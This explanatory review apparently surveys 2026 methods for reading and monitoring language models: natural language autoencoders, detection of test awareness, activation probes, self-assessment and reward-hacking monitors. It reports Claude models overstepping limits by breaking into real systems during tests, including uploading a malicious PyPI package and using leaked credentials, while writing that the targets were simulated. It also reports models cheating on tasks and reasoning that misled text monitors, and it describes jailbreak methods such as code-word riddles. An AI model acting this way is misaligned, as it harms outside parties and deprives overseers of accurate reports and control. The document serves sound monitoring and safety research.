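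Another way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one case, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned that word. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

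In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random edit did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it probably altered how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

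### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an autoencoder cited a source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such statements against the original texts and found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were true.

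All these checks concern what was in the text. An investigator mainly wants to know how the model interpreted it, and there is no original to compare that interpretation with. The researchers indirectly checked statements about being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response from Opus 4.6 and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested.

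The method flagged test awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates, and steering the model towards or away from test awareness raised or lowered the rate, as expected. But in a test of whether the model would commit blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it. The method's descriptions could miss awareness even at tokens next to an open statement of it. The rates can therefore help compare tests, but a low rate doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested.

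The study didn't compare this with asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that might also work, but the question could prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model could lie. Asking certainly takes less compute, because the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to read more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript in full.

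### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that tries to please reward models. This time they used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and varied its tools. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents. An agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew about reward-model biases as a recognised phenomenon.

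Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't help agents with or without the training data, because it revealed individual biases but not what connected them.

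Text search was still hard to beat when agents searched the right data. Agents with only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents with all the data, who mostly searched data from the later stages of training. The natural language autoencoder did not help agents who had only the pretraining data. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them explain behaviours they had already noticed by talking to the model.

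The test was also somewhat favourable to the new tool. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the secret, so it could have supplied the phrase about reward models from its own weights instead of reading it in the activation. The phrase would help an auditor find the secret either way, but if it came from the weights, it would be poor evidence of what the activation encoded.

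### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

By spring 2026, internal methods had become a small part of Anthropic's case that its models were safe. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic took some reassurance from the "limited amount" of this work on recent models. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to use simulated targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

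In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. At first, Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) treated whether the model believed this as an open question and listed internal methods among the ways to answer it. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the model's statements.

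Most of the evidence for that change came from text. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the transcript from just before the model settled on its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

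The researchers then looked for doubts the model had not written down. They used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had a description suggesting something was real.

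Anthropic reasonably calls these results inconclusive on their own. The web pages were real. Where the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the description mentioned a real one with a "Pay US$1.00" button. An activation could represent a page as looking genuine even if the model had concluded that the whole internet was a copy. Running the same tools on a model in a simulation would help show how often they produce this signal by mistake.

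The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether it was doing harm. In 103 of 2,430 replies that denied it, the descriptions consistently mentioned rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text.

The researchers asked a second model, an unreleased one that had broken into another company's system, whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 210 replies it said no but carried on anyway, and ten of these had a consistent signal of rationalisation. The signal was absent from a comparison group of replies in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That could be a real difference, but the signal appeared in only about 5% of the first group, so a small comparison group could easily contain no cases by chance.

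In a third incident, the model's beliefs were clearer from the text. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and, when asked, usually said it had permission to attack. Adding a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it accessed the company's site from about 69% to 23%. This showed that permission affected the model's behavior, without researchers having to read its activations.

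Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But written reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. One of Anthropic's text monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Probes for cyberattacks, applied only to the model's actions, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three incidents. Anthropic doesn't use these probes in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much legitimate activity there.

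The best lead on why Mythos 5 behaved this way was a gap in its training. Anthropic had left out some exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took a version from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of these exercises. The new version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The researchers still did not find a single root cause.

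## Evidence from systems in use

Google DeepMind put its Gemini probes into service after offline tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI now run activation probes on real traffic. Anthropic uses one to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while OpenAI uses its probes to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, has used classifiers on a model's internal states to find personal information in text. These systems show that a probe needs little enough compute to run on all traffic. It is much harder to learn from a live service how many cases a probe misses. Anthropic has since introduced a text-based method that needs almost as little compute.

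### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

Anthropic's earlier defence used one text classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two ways around it. Attackers could split a dangerous question among the functions of a computer program and tell Claude to reassemble it, or they could get Claude to answer in code words. In one example, a riddle about how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" is a disguised question about making hydrochloric acid. An answer in the same terms appears harmless when a classifier checks it without the question.

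Anthropic therefore switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question while Claude is still writing. Attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, Anthropic first put a smaller text classifier in front of the main one, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

The researchers developed the probe on Claude Sonnet 4. It joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, because probes using fewer layers let more attacks through. Even so, they estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes only about 377,000 operations per token.

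The probe has to produce a score at every token so that the system can stop Claude in the middle of an answer, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because the same words appear once with each label. The researchers instead averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position a weight in the training penalty:

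w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

where z̄_t is the average for the 16 tokens ending at token t. If the average is −5 in the chemistry lesson and 3 in the weapons passage, each position in the weapons passage counts e^8, or about 3,000, times as much. The probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule makes a confident false alarm very costly, which is appropriate when a single alarm cuts off the answer.

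On about 7,000 exchanges collected from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the two scores worked much better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers.

This is because a probe and a text classifier make less similar mistakes than two text classifiers do. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of 100 attacks. Combining them doesn't help if they miss the same 10, but if their mistakes are unrelated, only about one attack gets past both. Anthropic's two text classifiers mostly agreed about which exchanges looked most dangerous, while the probe's ranking differed more from theirs. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each detector, which slightly overstates how well the combination works, but equal weights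 did nearly as well.

The system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs a probe on every exchange and sends those above a threshold to the text classifier. It then combines the raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives a disguised attack a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.2, so the probe can outweigh the classifier's mistake. As in any cascade, the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't pass to it.

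Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would have refused about 500, or 0.05%.

| System | Computation (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
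| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving comes mainly from removing the first text classifier, which used about 77% of the older cascade's compute. The remaining 6.4 units went to the second classifier, which checked about 10% of traffic. Checking 5.5% instead takes about 3.5 units, and the probe adds almost nothing. Anthropic had earlier reported that its original classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If that figure still applies, the new system adds a little under 1%.

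Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it had published for its first system, but the older cascade already refused only 0.036%. The probe let the defence run with much less compute but did not reduce refusals.

It is less clear whether this made the defence stronger. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts looking for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. No strategy worked on all eight, and only one counted as a serious weakness, meaning that it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five. At the older cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have revealed 1.7 serious weaknesses on average. If discoveries are independent, there is a 48% chance of finding one or none at that rate, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

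Paid testers also don't represent every attacker. None of them found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the older cascade, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The human testing is good evidence that the probe-based system is hard to break. It is also consistent with the system being about as strong as its predecessor at an eighth of the cost.

### How OpenAI checks for missed cases

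OpenAI's main concern is that its own agents might take unauthorised actions. On 29 October 2026, it described several layers of monitoring. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, Layer 1 is a language model that reviews activity, Layer 2 is an agent that investigates further, and Layer 3 is a larger automated investigation. People then decide how to respond.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that if monitoring gets harder with later models by as much as it did with GPT-6 Astra, the company would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI said it was investigating alternatives to monitoring written reasoning, including activation monitoring.

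The probes pass what they flag to the next layer, along with a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. This second group lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. Suppose its agents take a million actions in a week. The probes flag 20,000 of them, and the next layer confirms that 560 are misbehaviour. A random 5% of the other 980,000 is 49,000 actions, and the next layer finds seven cases among them. Each case in the sample stands for 20 in the full traffic, so the estimates are

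missed cases = 7 / 0.05 = 140

share caught = 560 / (560 + 140) = 80%

Seven is a small number, and chance alone could have made it 3 or 14, so the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 290, and the share caught from about 66% to 91%. Even if the sample had contained no misbehaviour, the traffic could still have contained about 60 missed cases. If the probes missed a single disastrous action, the sample would have a 95% chance of missing it too.

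The estimate also assumes that the next layer detects all the misbehaviour in the sample. If the reviewer overlooks half of the cases there, the probes have missed about 280 cases rather than 140. A larger sample won't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that neither the probes nor the reviewer can detect. It would help to have people read part of the sample, or to add recorded and simulated incidents whose nature is known. OpenAI also tests its monitors on such incidents.

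Reviewing the sample takes far more computation than running the probes. In the example, the sample gives the next layer more than twice as much work as the flagged actions do. If the reviewer used a quarter as much computation as the model it watches, reading 5% of the traffic would add 1.25% to the computation needed to run that model. But without the sample, OpenAI would have no ordinary traffic in which to check for actions the probes missed.

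The same sample could show whether the probes do better than simpler methods that watch behaviour, a question the blog post *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface-Level Monitoring Enough?* raises about internal methods. OpenAI could run a text monitor that needs little compute on all the traffic, set it to flag as many actions as the probes do, and use the sample to compare how many cases each one misses.

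### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-based method that takes little compute and that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

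A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again. Claude doesn't, because it already stores intermediate results for every token in its KV cache so that it can continue writing. Self-assessment reuses these results and adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. A probe also needs little extra computation because it reuses work the model has already done. Unlike a probe, self-assessment gives a verdict in words, and changing what it looks for may only require rewording the instruction. Cunningham and colleagues' suffix probe falls between the two, since it reads an activation after a similar instruction.

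On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the method adds less than 2% to the computation on real traffic.

Asking a model to assess itself works much better when the model is more capable. Anthropic tested models of four sizes, and at a 1% false positive rate, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A company that serves a small model may therefore get little from this method, while the developer of a leading model gets a better monitor with each new release.

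Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, studied the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. The training penalised only errors in the assessment, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful requests or the answers in the same examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using a valid format, giving correct verdicts and categories, noticing its own refusals, and giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's.

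凤凰网 contrasts self-assessment with probes, which it describes as limited to categories fixed in advance. In one experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and Claude still caught nearly as many of these violations as before. For fraud, it caught at least 80 to 90%. This is an advantage when nobody has yet collected examples of a new kind of misuse.

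The contrast with probes does not always hold, though. For example, the probe for high-stakes conversations worked on kinds of text that were not in its training data. A fair comparison would remove the same categories from a probe's training data and test both methods on the same conversations.

When self-assessment was used to block attacks in real time, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker immediately knows which wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore uses it to find misuse afterwards, which gives attackers no signal that would help them adapt. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

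Grouping the flags also makes a 1% false positive rate more manageable. If an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%. But a business with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would average about ten false flags, so the team also has to consider the priority scores and traffic volume. Real errors aren't independent, since a security firm may ask the same alarming but legitimate question many times.

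Anthropic says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the method led investigators to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance scams that trick victims into fake investments.

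These findings make self-assessment the strongest alternative to probes for detecting misuse by customers. The two methods could also work together. A probe can stop an answer while Claude is writing it, and self-assessment can check the finished conversation for kinds of harm the probe wasn't trained to detect.

### Goodfire's monitors for cheating

Relying on a model's own assessment is riskier when the model is the suspected wrongdoer. A model that has just cheated on a task may also deny it, whereas a probe doesn't need the model's cooperation. Goodfire sells monitors for this purpose, based on its research in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

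Goodfire checked what its direction for reward hacking represents by looking for the ordinary internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it would need later in a faint pattern. Neither text resembles the synthetic code used to find the direction, which suggests that the direction tracks gaming a measure in general. But these texts don't show how often the direction also activates during honest work.

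The company tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on three common benchmarks for agents. The cheating it counted included copying a known solution from memory when the model was told to solve the problem independently. The company says its probes detect the signal "quite effectively" and work well beyond their training data. A customer could use an alarm to pause a training run, or to find impossible tasks and faulty tests that encourage cheating and fix them before training continues.

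Goodfire argues that having a second language model read everything is slow and "prohibitively expensive", citing Anthropic's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, which covered 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's experience with self-assessment weakens this argument, because a model can judge a conversation in words for less than 2% extra computation if its intermediate results are still in memory. Goodfire's better argument is that a probe may detect cheating that the model wouldn't report. Evidence for this would have to come from customers' training runs, with people checking random samples of the alarms and of the runs without alarms.

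### What service data can and cannot show

Companies can measure some things in service, such as cost and the refusal rate, without knowing which conversations are harmful. The refusal rate also limits how high the false positive rate can be. If a system refuses 0.05% of all traffic and nearly all traffic is harmless, it can't be refusing much more than 0.05% of harmless requests. Offline tests can't establish this limit, because researchers choose the harmless prompts and usually make them harder than ordinary ones.

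Measuring the share of harmful conversations that a detector catches requires labeled conversations. No company can have people read millions of them, so the labels usually come from another classifier. Anthropic's figure of 78% for self-assessment measures agreement with a stronger classifier. Suppose a service has 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. It might catch none of the remaining 200 or all of them, so its true positive rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

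As with AISI's labels for cheating, labels from a stronger classifier can make a detector look worse than it is. If the classifier misses misuse in a conversation, the detector's correct flag counts as a false alarm. This probably happens, because Anthropic reports that self-assessment has found misuse that other methods missed.

Sometimes a company has no record of the alarms. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a setting meant only for internal use stopped Anthropic from blocking biological-weapons requests in contractors' conversations with Claude. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody could later look up what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

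To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised attack exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the marked transcripts, but reading a random sample of the unmarked ones would have shown more about what Sonnet 5 missed. OpenAI's 5% sample makes such a check possible for its agents.

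Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model less useful, without warning, to people the company suspected of developing rival language models. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the safeguard could work by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's parameters or steering its activations.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures show how rarely the safeguard would act, but not how often it would be right. Secrecy also removed one of the few outside checks on false positives, because users can't report a mistake if they don't know they were flagged. After strong criticism, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible and to send flagged requests to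 the older Claude Opus 4.8. It expected the visible version to produce more false positives.
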